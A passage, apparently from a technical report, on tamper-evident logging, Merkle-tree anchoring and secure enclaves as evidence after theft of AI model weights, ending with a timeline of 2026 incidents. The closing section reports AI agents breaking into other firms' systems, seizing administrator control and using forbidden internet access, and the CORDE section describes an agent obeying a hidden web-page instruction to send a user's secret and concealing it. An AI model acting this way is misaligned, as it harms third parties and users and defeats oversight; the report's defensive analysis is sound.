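H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The last fingerprint therefore depends on every entry in the log.

Suppose a log records how many gigabytes an account read in each of four hours: 12, 450, 8 and 9. Real fingerprints are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function. The fingerprint starts at zero. For each new entry, the function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 17, adds the entry, and keeps the last three digits. An intruder then changes the 450 to a 3.

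| Hour | Original entry | Original fingerprint | Altered entry | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 012 | 12 | 012 |
| 2 | 450 | 654 | 3 | 207 |
| 3 | 8 | 126 | 8 | 527 |
| 4 | 9 | 151 | 9 | 968 |

If the intruder leaves the stored fingerprints alone, an auditor who recalculates them gets 207 where the log has 654, and knows that the alteration starts in hour 2. A more careful intruder also replaces the last three fingerprints. The altered log is then internally consistent, and only someone who kept a copy of the original 151 can detect the change.

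With the toy function, the intruder could also change the last entry from 9 to 192 and bring the final fingerprint back to 151. SHA-256 prevents this in practice. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that if two different logs end in the same fingerprint, then at some step two different inputs must have produced the same output. A forger would have to find such a pair, which nobody has publicly done for SHA-256.

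### Forward-secure keys

One way to stop the careful intruder is to give the logger a secret key and have it attach a code to each entry that only someone with the key can calculate. But an intruder who takes over the machine also gets the key. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved this by replacing the key after every entry. The logger hashes the current key to get the next one and erases the old one:

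Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the starting key, A₀, and can calculate all the others from it. If an intruder takes over the server just after entry 1,000, he finds key 1,001 and can calculate every later key, but he can't work backwards to key 1,000, so he can't forge earlier entries. Keys with this property are called forward-secure.

The intruder can still write anything from entry 1,001 onwards. He can also delete the whole file, but the trusted machine will detect this the next time it communicates with the server. Schneier and Kelsey think that how often the two machines should communicate depends on how often the designers expect a takeover.

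To check a single entry, an auditor has to calculate all the earlier keys, which *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) counts as a practical drawback. This drawback matters less at a training site. A server that writes 20 entries a second uses about 631 million keys a year, and a processor that calculates ten million hashes a second would calculate them all in about a minute.

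A break-in creates log entries before the intruder has full control, but if the logger queues them to be signed later, the intruder may gain control in time to change them. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Nitro that signs each entry inside the operating system's kernel as the event happens, then replaces the key at once. Nitro also encrypts the stored codes used to check the log. Otherwise an intruder could delete the latest entries, put back an older code that matches the shortened log, and pass the check.

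Forward-secure keys do little to stop a provider from altering its own log. If the provider owns both the server and the machine that holds A₀, it can recompute every key and rewrite the log from the first entry.

### Merkle trees

Someone outside the company therefore has to keep a fingerprint of the log and check the log against it. Checking an entry in a hash chain is laborious because the outsider needs the data for every step between that entry and the fingerprint.

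A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. This last hash, the root, is the fingerprint of the whole log. In the four-record example in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, changing one record changes its hash, then the hash of its pair, then the root.

Suppose the provider wants to prove that the 450-gigabyte entry is in the four-hour log. It gives the auditor that entry, the hash of hour 1, and the combined hash of hours 3 and 4. She hashes the entry, combines the result with the hash of hour 1, combines that with the hash of hours 3 and 4, and compares the answer with the root she already has. This is an inclusion proof. It needed two hashes from the provider because four entries make a tree with two levels of pairing, and each doubling of the log adds one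 more:

2³⁰ entries = 1,073,741,824 entries → 30 hashes × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

At the earlier estimate of 20 events per second from each of 2,500 servers, a training site would write about a billion log entries in six hours. For two years of entries in a hash tree, a proof that one entry is in the log would need 42 hashes, or 1,344 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) reported a proof of about 3 kilobytes for one event in a tree of 80 million. A hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

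The auditor also wants to know that the operator has only added entries to the end of the log since she last looked. Suppose she holds the root of the first four entries and the log now has eight. The logger sends her a consistency proof, which in this case is the combined hash of entries five to eight. She hashes her old root together with it and should get the new root. Logs of other lengths need more hashes, but Crosby and Wallach show that the number is at most twice the height of the tree, or 60 for 2³⁰ entries. If the operator has changed an old entry, or cut off the end of the log and continued from there, it can't produce a valid proof.

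These proofs would be useful at a shared site, because the provider could prove one entry to the developer while revealing only hashes of other customers' records. Beshane (2026) warns in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that hashing doesn't hide a value that is easy to guess, because someone could hash every likely account name and compare the results. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

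Crosby and Wallach also attach labels to the branches. If each branch is labelled with the largest transfer beneath it, the provider can hand over every transfer above 100 gigabytes and prove that it left none out. Labels can also let a company delete door records on schedule and prove that it deleted nothing else, but the company has to choose the labels when it starts the log.

### Anchoring the log every minute

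Anchoring means regularly sending the current root to an outside party. Suppose the Frankfurt provider does this every 60 seconds. Once it has sent the 23:31 root, nobody can change an entry that root covers without creating a mismatch. Someone could still rewrite later entries without detection until the 23:32 root is sent. At 50,000 events per second, that is at most three million entries, and a shorter interval reduces the number proportionally.

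The copying on Wednesday ran from 23:30 to 02:40, so about 190 roots would have gone to the outside party during that time. To hide the start of the copying, the thief would have had to take over the log store and edit the entries within the first minute. A day's roots take up 46 kilobytes, and the outside party can't read any log entries from them.

*CUSTOS* (2026), a paper on preserving evidence during an intrusion, describes 1,000 trials on a log of 10,000 entries anchored every 1,000 records. Each trial altered a field, deleted an entry or replaced the name of the account responsible. The paper claims detection only for changes made after anchoring, and only while the signing key is safe.

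An intruder can also stop the roots from going out, so the outside party needs an alarm for missing ones. If no roots arrived for ten minutes, the investigator would know to examine that period closely, but couldn't tell from the gap alone what had happened.

Anchoring works only if someone checks the log against the roots. Crosby and Wallach point out that if an operator knows nobody will check a particular root, it can tamper with everything beneath it. The operator could also keep two versions of the log, sending the root of one to a regulator and the root of the other to the developer. The two recipients can detect this by comparing roots and demanding a consistency proof.

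When a check fails, the investigator knows that someone changed the log, but not who did it or what the original entry was. She needs another copy of the log to find that out. With Nitro, she can at least identify the genuine entries that precede the change.

### False entries, missing events and dishonest outsiders

A log can pass every check and still be false if the logger wrote something untrue. The Frankfurt storage log correctly recorded the administrator's account, but a thief was using that account. A compromised machine can also write false entries, which a Merkle tree will protect as well as true ones. Seyedkazemi Ardebili admits that anyone who holds the signing key of his NovaFabric system can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

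Investigators usually detect false entries through contradictions between logs. If the storage log shows an account reading 3 gigabytes but the network records show 450 gigabytes leaving the same server, one of them is wrong. The comparison is much more reliable when different people administer the two logs. Running the logger inside protected hardware would make it harder to falsify entries.

The methods also can't prove that the logger recorded every event. If entries have consecutive numbers, an investigator can see that someone removed one, but an event that never reached the logger leaves no gap in the numbering. She has to look for indirect signs, such as a server that sent nothing for an hour, or a door record of a technician's visit with no matching login.

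*A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) presents a tool for checking records of agents that work with one another. If the records are intact but lack something needed to answer a question, the tool returns "inconclusive" instead of a finding. Investigators should do the same. For example, a company that reports no log entry for a transfer should also report how many entries its logger dropped during the period it searched.

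The outside party may be dishonest or careless. If it holds the only copy of the root, it can help the operator by replacing that copy with the root of a rewritten log. The rewritten log will then pass the check, and the fraud may never be discovered. If a second, independent party also held a copy, the investigator would find two different roots for the same minute and know that at least one was false.

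### Speed and safe storage

Calculating hashes takes little time. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a logging library for AI-assisted work, reports about 44,600 protected events per second on one processor core. Each event takes about 22 microseconds, which is 93 times as long as recording it without protection but still far less than the tens to hundreds of milliseconds that a typical step by an AI model takes.

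The harder problem is keeping every entry when the machine is busy. Zhao and colleagues compared Nitro with QuickLog2, the best earlier tamper-evident system they knew of, in seven stress tests on virtual machines with 36 logical processor cores, repeating each test 30 times. QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of the log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. The slowdown from Nitro was also 10 to 25 times smaller in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times smaller in ordinary work such as web browsing.

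The researchers also added Nitro's signing method to a fast logger that had no tamper protection. The logger lost less than 5% of its data in every test without signing, but between 10% and 52% with it. A site that adds tamper protection to its existing logger should therefore measure the losses under heavy load. If a logger drops events under load, an intruder could flood the server with harmless events so that the record of his own actions is probably lost too. Zhao and colleagues tested their own system, but they have published the code.

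Beshane's 2026 paper examines when a logger may truthfully report that it has stored an entry. Before doing something important, a program sends the logger an entry and waits for a reply. If the logger replies while the entry is still in temporary memory, a crash could erase the entry after the program has acted. Waiting until the entry is on disk prevents this but delays the program. Beshane's logger can work either way, and it signs a receipt stating whether the entry had reached the disk.

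He tested it on an Apple M4 Pro processor with four requests running at once. Each result is the median of 20 runs.

| System | Test conditions | Speed | Delay or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosby and Wallach, 2009 | 80 million system events, one core | 1,750 events per second; 10,500 with the signing done elsewhere | Not compared here |
| AuditWeave, 2026 | One 2.8 GHz core | About 44,600 events per second | About 0.02 milliseconds per event |
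| Nitro, 2025 | 36 logical cores, seven stress tests | 10 to 25 times better than earlier systems | 0 to 2.2% of log data lost |
| Beshane, 2026: reply before the entry is on disk | Four requests at once | 27,193 requests per second | 0.14 milliseconds |
| Beshane, 2026: reply after the entry is on disk | Four requests at once | About 242 requests per second | 16 milliseconds |

Waiting for the disk made the logger about 112 times slower. Running more requests at once didn't help, because the logger writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. With eight at once, each request waited about 32 milliseconds.

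A single central log of this kind couldn't keep up with 50,000 events per second, but each server writes only 20 per second, less than a tenth of what one log can handle. A 16-millisecond delay seems acceptable for an agent's commands, since the model takes at least that long to generate its next step. Network records are less urgent, so the logger can write them to disk in batches.

Beshane acknowledges that the released software did not reproduce the speeds reported in one of his earlier papers, so he set the plan for this test before running it. He also notes that the test covers only one machine with a simple set of rules and no network.

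Even an entry on disk isn't safe from an intruder who controls the machine. Beshane's system doesn't copy entries elsewhere or prevent someone from restoring an older version of the whole log. At a training site, an entry should count as safely stored only when the central store has a copy and an anchored root covers it. Anchoring takes little time. Beshane's software built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds, so at that rate a minute's three million entries would take about three seconds.

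### Who should hold the root

The holder should be someone who would refuse to help the operator rewrite the log. A provider that signs its own logs doesn't meet this test. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on anchoring agents' logs to a blockchain, makes this point about Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects its logs with digests but requires customers to trust Amazon. That trust is little help to a customer in a dispute with Amazon.

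| Holder | Why it might refuse to help the operator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | It may have to investigate the operator | Needs a system that runs day and night; a developer may distrust a foreign government |
| Auditor | Its reputation depends on its independence | The operator pays it and can replace it |
| Public log | Anyone can copy the roots and compare them | Anyone can also see when the roots stop |
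| Rival firms | They gain little by protecting a competitor | They could falsely claim a mismatch, or share an interest in hiding bad news |

A regulator would be a natural choice because it will also receive the incident report. But none of the reporting duties described earlier gives an agency this job, so a site would have to arrange it separately.

Besides holding a log's roots, auditors can read the entries and run the checks under a confidentiality agreement. Crosby and Wallach imagine accounting firms doing this for their corporate customers. Crosby and Wallach also suggest publishing roots in a newspaper, which would make the roots hard to withdraw, but newspapers come out far too infrequently for a training site.

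The best precedent for a public log is the system that records the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Under *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a specification from the internet standards body IETF, a log issues a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts. If the log later can't prove that it included one of those certificates, the failure is evidence that it is not working correctly.

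Publishing roots on a blockchain removes the need to rely on one designated log, but Kao notes that the fees can be unpredictable. At ten cents per root, publishing one every minute would cost about $52,600 a year, or $876 for one every hour.

Rival developers could hold one another's roots through a method that Schneier and Kelsey call cross-linking. Two machines exchange their current fingerprints, and each records the other's in its own log. A developer that wanted to rewrite its own history would then need its rival to rewrite the other log too. Each developer should also sign a receipt for any root it receives, so that it cannot later deny having accepted it.

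The two companies at a shared site could start by checking each other's logs for changes. They already have a contract, and their interests may conflict after a theft. If the Frankfurt provider and developer disagreed about whether the phone call came at 02:15 or 03:15, neither could have changed its call records to support its account without the other being able to detect it.

But both companies might want to hide a theft from a regulator, so they should exchange roots every minute and send one every hour to an auditor or a public log. Even if they conspired, they could then rewrite at most the last hour of the log unnoticed.

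## What secure enclaves can and cannot show after a breach

A secure enclave makes it harder for a compromised machine to log false entries. The chip signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and an administrator's password isn't enough to forge that signature. If the weights stay encrypted until a machine produces an acceptable statement, investigators also get a list of every machine that received the key. As of early December 2026, sites use enclaves voluntarily, and none of the reporting duties described earlier requires them.

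### From start-up to the decryption key

Suppose the Frankfurt provider starts a server that will hold a developer's weights. The developer rents a confidential virtual machine on it. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and one server can run several. A confidential one is an enclave that can hold a complete operating system. AMD and Intel both make processors that support confidential virtual machines.

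The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. That key certifies the keys that sign the chip's reports, and a chain of certificates links these signing keys back to the manufacturer. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that without the chain, a signature proves only that some key signed the report.

When the machine starts, the firmware loads a small loader program, which loads the operating system. Before each program runs, the machine hashes it and adds the hash to a register, a small protected store:

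register ← H(register ‖ H(next program))

The register's value comes from a hash chain like those in tamper-evident logs. If an intruder replaces the operating system with one that copies the weights out, the register will have a different value.

The processor also encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that no software can read. The provider's hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines on a server, still moves this memory but can read only the encrypted version. This protection doesn't cover data that leaves the enclave, so if the software inside sends the weights to another server without encrypting them, anyone on the route can read them.

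The developer's key service then decides whether to release the key to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by an AI security company and a frontier developer, describes this exchange for machines that run finished models. With a random number added to prevent the reuse of old reports, it works like this:

1. The key service sends the enclave a random number that it has just chosen.
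2. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation containing the measurements, the random number and the public key.
3. The key service checks the signature, the certificates and the firmware version, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
4. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the enclave has the private key needed to open it.
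5. The key service logs the release.

An approved value can be trusted only if someone has read the source code and confirmed that the finished program was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which two companies compile the same code separately and get identical files. Without this check, the company that builds the program could add a hidden function that leaks the weights.

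The key service is an attractive target. A cloud company's built-in key service is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the release policy to gain access. The developer can instead run its own key service, on its own machine or inside the enclave, though both are harder to build securely. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline until someone needs to decrypt the weights. Investigators need the history of policy changes as well as the list of key releases, since a thief could approve his own software for ten minutes and then restore the old policy.

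### Protecting a training run on many accelerators

AI accelerators are separate devices from the main processor, so they need their own protection. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre accelerators have their own keys and produce attestations. The confidential virtual machine checks the accelerator's attestation and opens an encrypted connection to the accelerator. It can then pass that attestation and its own to the key service.

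Training is difficult to protect because the accelerators constantly exchange data. In one common method, each accelerator works on different examples, and they then combine their corrections to the model. With enclaves switched on, the sender must encrypt every message, and the receiver must decrypt it and check that nobody changed it.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that using trusted execution environments (TEEs) on four GPUs made each training step take an average of 8.68 times as long. For GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, each step took 41.6 times as long. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced that to 3.03 times.

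More recent results are much better. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators in one server, with the protection on and then off.

| Model | Time without protection | Time with protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
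| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, only some active at a time | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

All the extra time came from encrypted traffic between the accelerators, while the calculations ran at full speed. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, so an independent replication would be useful.

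At the rental price assumed earlier, a 90-day run on 20,000 accelerators costs $86.4 million. A slowdown of 11% to 13% would add between $9.5 million and $11.2 million, but only if it stayed the same across 2,500 servers. The slowdown may well be worse at that scale, because accelerators in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network cards, and NVIDIA's protection blocks this route. The data has to pass through each server's main processor instead, over an encrypted connection that carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each accelerator. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across servers.

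NVIDIA's newest system extends confidential computing to a larger unit. NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin Platform* describes a rack in which it covers all 72 accelerators and 36 processors. According to VentureBeat, this is the first rack to protect the processors, the accelerators and the links between them. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. None of the three sources reports a training speed. A run on 20,000 accelerators would need 278 of these racks, so the traffic between racks would still matter.

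A standard called TDISP could eventually let a network card join the protected area, which would restore the direct route. Asad and Grunseid note that the necessary hardware and driver support wasn't yet available for the system they tested.

Protecting a finished model while it answers requests causes a much smaller slowdown. Asad and Grunseid measured about 1% to 3% with well-configured software. With poorly configured software on a single accelerator, the slowdown was 35% to 39%, mainly because the processor had to wait for each piece of output before preparing the next step. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud already offers confidential virtual machines with H100s.

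A training site could therefore start by using secure enclaves on the machines that test models, convert checkpoints and hold keys, and wait to use them for the main training run until someone has measured the overhead at scale. Until then, the key service's records would not show a theft from the training servers' memory.

### What enclave records can answer

| Investigator's question | What enclave records can show | Records needed for the rest |
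|---|---|---|
| Which software and firmware did the machine load? | The measurements in the attestation | Configuration files and records of later changes |
| Was debug mode on? | The debug setting, if the attestation includes it | Door records, in case someone tampered with the hardware |
| Which environment received the key, and when? | The key service's log and the attestation for each release | Job records showing what the environment did next |
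| Did an authorized person misuse approved software? | Only that the software was approved | Login and job records |
| Did the approved code have a flaw? | The exact version to examine | A code review, and signs that someone used the flaw |
| Did data leave by another route? | Nothing about traffic outside the enclave | Network records |
| Were the inputs true? | At most, a fingerprint of the data | The history of who edited the data |
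| Did the server also run something else? | Nothing about a second virtual machine | Scheduler and power records |

Debug mode can let someone stop a program and read its memory. AMD's and Intel's attestations show whether a virtual machine allowed debugging. Accelerators need the same check, because Asad and Grunseid could switch on a debug mode in theirs to trace individual commands.

The time of a key release comes from the key service's clock. The random number shows that the enclave produced its attestation after the service asked for it, but it doesn't give the date. The key service therefore needs an accurate clock and a tamper-evident log.

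A measurement can also omit something important. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security firm Trail of Bits found many weaknesses of this kind. If a program starts by reading a setting that the measurement doesn't cover, someone can change what the program does without changing the measurement.

An attestation also doesn't cover the whole server. A provider could run an approved virtual machine and a secret one on the same hardware. Gloria Z calculates that a site with 10,000 accelerators could perform 10²⁴ operations, a limit proposed for an international treaty, in about 100 days by diverting 1% of its computing power. To find out whether somebody secretly ran a stolen model at the site, an investigator has to look at the scheduler, the power use and the network.

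### A stolen checkpoint for sale

Suppose that on 14 May a stranger offers a developer's model for sale and sends part of the file as proof. The developer's engineers find that this part matches a checkpoint saved on 2 March. The site trains inside enclaves, encrypts each checkpoint with its own key before storing it, and releases the key only after a successful attestation.

The investigators first check the key service's log against the roots the service sent to an outside party. The log lists 2,502 releases of this checkpoint's key. The key went to 2,500 training servers on 3 March, when the run restarted after a crash. A test server received it on 9 March, and a program that prepares models for other data centres received it on 20 April.

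For each release, the investigators verify the signature and certificates, and compare the measurements with the list approved on that date. They also check the firmware version and the debug setting. All 2,502 releases pass, and nobody has edited the release policy since February.

If the hardware and the key service worked properly, the investigators can conclude that the service didn't release the key to unapproved software, and that a thief who only copied the encrypted file from storage couldn't have read it. They can also conclude that the data centres that serve customers never received this key, and can therefore check those sites last. In an ordinary investigation, they might have spent weeks ruling out those sites one by one.

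The export program is the best place to start, because its normal job is to send weights off-site, though the thief could still have exploited a flaw in the training software, which held these weights in memory before it saved the checkpoint. Whoever starts the export program types in a destination. The measurement doesn't cover the destination, so an export to the developer's data centre in Dublin produces the same measurement as an export to a thief's rented server.

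From this point the investigators need ordinary logs. The job records show that an engineer's account started the export to an unfamiliar address at 22:10 on 20 April. The network records show that two terabytes were sent to that address, starting at 22:14. According to the login records, someone used the engineer's valid token from her usual laptop. She may have stolen the model herself, or an intruder may have taken control of her laptop while she was at dinner, so the investigators have to examine the laptop and talk to her.

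The enclave records would have been more useful if one release had failed the check. An unknown measurement on 20 April would have identified the machine and the minute, and the policy history would have shown which account had approved the software. The developer could have prevented this theft by building a fixed list of destinations into the export program. The measurement would then have covered the list, so a version with the thief's address added would not have received the key.

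### Records made while the software runs

An attestation made at start-up is weak evidence about a server that has been running for six weeks. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) describes a way to extend the attestation with a log of the program files and libraries that a confidential virtual machine runs.

Their system uses a feature of AMD's processors that divides a virtual machine into levels of privilege. A small monitor runs at the highest level, and the operating system runs one level below, where it can't alter the monitor. Before the operating system runs a file as a program, it has to send a request to the monitor. The monitor hashes the part of the file that contains the program's instructions, checks the hash against a signed list, and allows or refuses the request.

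The monitor logs each decision and adds the entry's hash to a register, as the machine does with other hashes at start-up. An auditor sends a random number, receives the log and a signed copy of the register, and checks the log against the register by recomputing the hash chain.

In tests, a 4-kilobyte program took 1.08 to 1.11 times as long as usual to start, and a 1-megabyte program took about 8.5 to 9.2 times as long because the monitor had more to hash. Loading 16 libraries took roughly 2.5 times as long. A training program starts once and then runs for days or weeks, so a slow start shouldn't matter much.

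The system has larger problems at a training site. Mao and Chang assume that the operating system always calls the monitor, but an intruder who controls the operating system might make it skip the call. The monitor also checks only files that contain machine instructions. Much training code is written in Python and run by a separate program called an interpreter, so the log would presumably record the interpreter but not the developer's script. The system strictly forbids code that a program creates in memory while running, which could block some AI software. It also covers only the main processor, not the accelerators.

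*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system that records what leaves an enclave instead of what runs in it. CORDE is for AI agents that handle users' private data. Before an agent sends any of that data to an outside service, it must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that runs in a separate enclave. The agent can send the data only after the log confirms that it has stored the record.

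The company running the service could try to keep two logs and show the user the one with fewer entries. CORDE prevents this by giving each log its own key. The user checks that key before sending any data, and the agent's enclave can write only to the log that holds it. Each user's records are numbered consecutively, and the log signs the latest number when the user asks for the records, so a missing entry is easy to spot. The log also holds the key to saved conversations and releases it only to an enclave that runs the approved software and uses the same log.

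In one demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent did so and told the user only the opening hours, but the log contained the full request, including the secret. A second agent then examined the conversation inside the enclave and reported the cause without revealing the secret to the company.

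Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE with one H100 on 723 tasks that required frequent calls to outside services. The average task took 154.34 seconds, 0.44% longer than without the log. All 13,402 requests recorded independently at the receiving end matched an entry in the log.

This design could help with outward breaches. If a developer sent every command from a test agent through such a log, a victim could get an exact copy of what the agent had sent to the victim's server, and the agent couldn't have edited it. CORDE's log stored about 880 records per second. One log could handle the 5,000 agents assumed earlier, since they would create about 600 records per second at the per-agent rate in the test.

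CORDE tracks data that comes from users, so a developer would have to adapt it to trace stolen model weights. The researchers exclude leaks through the timing of messages and assume that the AI software inside the enclave won't send data out by itself. They also assume that the company won't hide information in a record, for example by encrypting it so that only the company can read it, but a thief inside the company would have no reason to avoid doing this. If too many of the log's machines crash at once, users may no longer be able to verify the old records.

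### The case for wider use

If a key service in the Frankfurt example had released the checkpoint's key only to approved enclaves, the stolen file alone would have been useless to the thief. Enclaves would also let the provider show, after a theft, that its own administrators had no ordinary way to read the weights.

Other researchers want to build the record-keeping into the accelerators. Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" in *Part II* of a series commissioned by the research funder ARIA. An extra processor would monitor each accelerator's work inside an enclosure protected against physical tampering. Developers could then prove claims about what they had trained without revealing how they trained it. The design would be open source so that rival companies or governments could check it for hidden access.

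The proposal is mainly meant for agreements between countries, where there may be nobody whom every side trusts to inspect the data centres, but it would also help investigators. The extra processor would ideally sit on the path that data takes into and out of the accelerator, perhaps replacing the network card, so that it could check the traffic directly instead of trusting the accelerator's own report. Its authors think an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough for records of past work, and that one that disables the accelerator is necessary only for promises about future use.

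The main problem is time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with this hardware built in would replace older ones in frontier training 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work, or between about August 2030 and late 2034 if work started in December 2026. Adding parts to existing accelerators would be faster, and software that uses today's enclaves would be fastest but less secure. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on such software to record how a developer trained a model. RAND warned in its guide that Mithril's product was still under development in August 2025 and unsuitable for real use.

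Gloria Z argues that commercial demand will pay for much of this work. She wrote her post for a governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view. She notes that Apple, Google and WhatsApp have already designed private AI services around enclaves. In these services, a user's device checks an attestation before sending data, and an auditor could run almost the same check. If the approved software includes a safety filter and an audit log, the auditor can confirm both are present without reading users' conversations. After an outward breach, a developer could use the same method to show that the software it had loaded included its monitors.

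Secure enclaves have been tried with a frontier developer at least once. Around late 2024, the non-profit OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute to test a model on private data without either side seeing the other's files. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how a researcher wrote the test using fake versions of the model and data. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code, and an enclave with one H100 ran it on the real files.

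The test was small, using GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's private one, and a data set of only five rows. Preparing, approving and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, but moving the files and running the code took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants found the technical details hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

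The trial showed that two organisations with secrets could agree on a computation and run it in an enclave within half an hour. It didn't test whether enclave records help after a breach. The enclave shut down and erased its contents as soon as it delivered the results, which protects privacy but leaves an investigator with only the logs kept elsewhere.

The same approach could still help during an investigation. The Frankfurt provider and the developer could approve a short program that searches all the network records inside an enclave and returns only the transfers from the developer's storage. The provider would then not have to hand over records that also cover other customers. Even if the approval took several hours, the companies could finish well within a 72-hour reporting period.

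### Chip makers, hidden memory and physical access

Every attestation depends on the company that made the chip. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could produce valid attestations for software that never ran, without having the chip. A developer investigating an ordinary thief can probably accept this risk, but a government that suspects a rival state would find it much harder to accept, especially if the manufacturer is based in that state. Gloria Z thinks open chip designs and keys from several independent parties would help, but she considers dependence on the manufacturer one of the hardest problems to solve.

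Flaws that the manufacturer discovers later can also weaken old evidence. Suppose it announces in June that the firmware a server ran in March had a serious flaw. The March attestations are still genuine, but they no longer show that the enclave protected its contents. Investigators can tell which attestations are affected only if the key service recorded the firmware version each time it released a key.

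Enclaves also make some traditional forensic work impossible. If the twelve machines whose memory the responders copied in Frankfurt had been running confidential virtual machines, copies made by the provider would have contained only encrypted data. NVIDIA's protection also disables the usual tools for tracing what a program does on an accelerator, because those tools could leak the protected data. An intruder who gets inside the enclave through a flaw in approved software therefore gets the same protection as the developer.

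A developer can put the investigator's tools inside the enclave before an incident. Mao and Chang mention a 2024 system called 00SEVen, which runs a privileged agent within a confidential virtual machine so that investigators can inspect the machine. The approved software has to include the agent from the start, because adding it later would change the measurement or require a restart, and a restart erases the memory. Anyone who can use the agent to read memory may also be able to read the weights, so two people should have to approve its use, and the machine should record each use in an outside log.

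Published physical attacks mean that an attestation can't be fully trusted if an attacker may have had physical access to the machine.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's 2024 study strongly recommended confidential computing for weights that need the study's two highest security levels, but only with protection against physical attacks. The accelerators on sale in March 2026 lacked that protection, so investigators also need door records, camera footage and the contractor's work orders to judge an attestation. If a technician spent an hour alone with a server in April, investigators should treat that server's later attestations with suspicion, even if every signature is valid.

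## How the reporting of the 2026 incidents compares with the deadlines

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Australian government disclosed incidents in which AI models accessed other people's systems during training, testing or internal use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and another of its agents opened non-public files on an Australian health statistics portal. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three companies, and one of its test models filed visa forms on a live State Department website.

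Comparing these notices with deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 15 days does not show that anyone broke a law. CIRCIA's duties had not started by early December 2026, New York's begin on 1 January 2027, and California's SB 53 was in force but may not have covered any of these incidents.

### Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It didn't yet know which model had carried out the attack.

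OpenAI describes its side of the events in a technical report of 26 August. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and made a public disclosure on 21 July.

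*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the first contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in early August. The difference doesn't affect the deadlines, because OpenAI hadn't yet connected the attack to its own agents.

Counted from the alert on 19 July, OpenAI told its victim quickly. But the company had seen several warning signs before then, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out:

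- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

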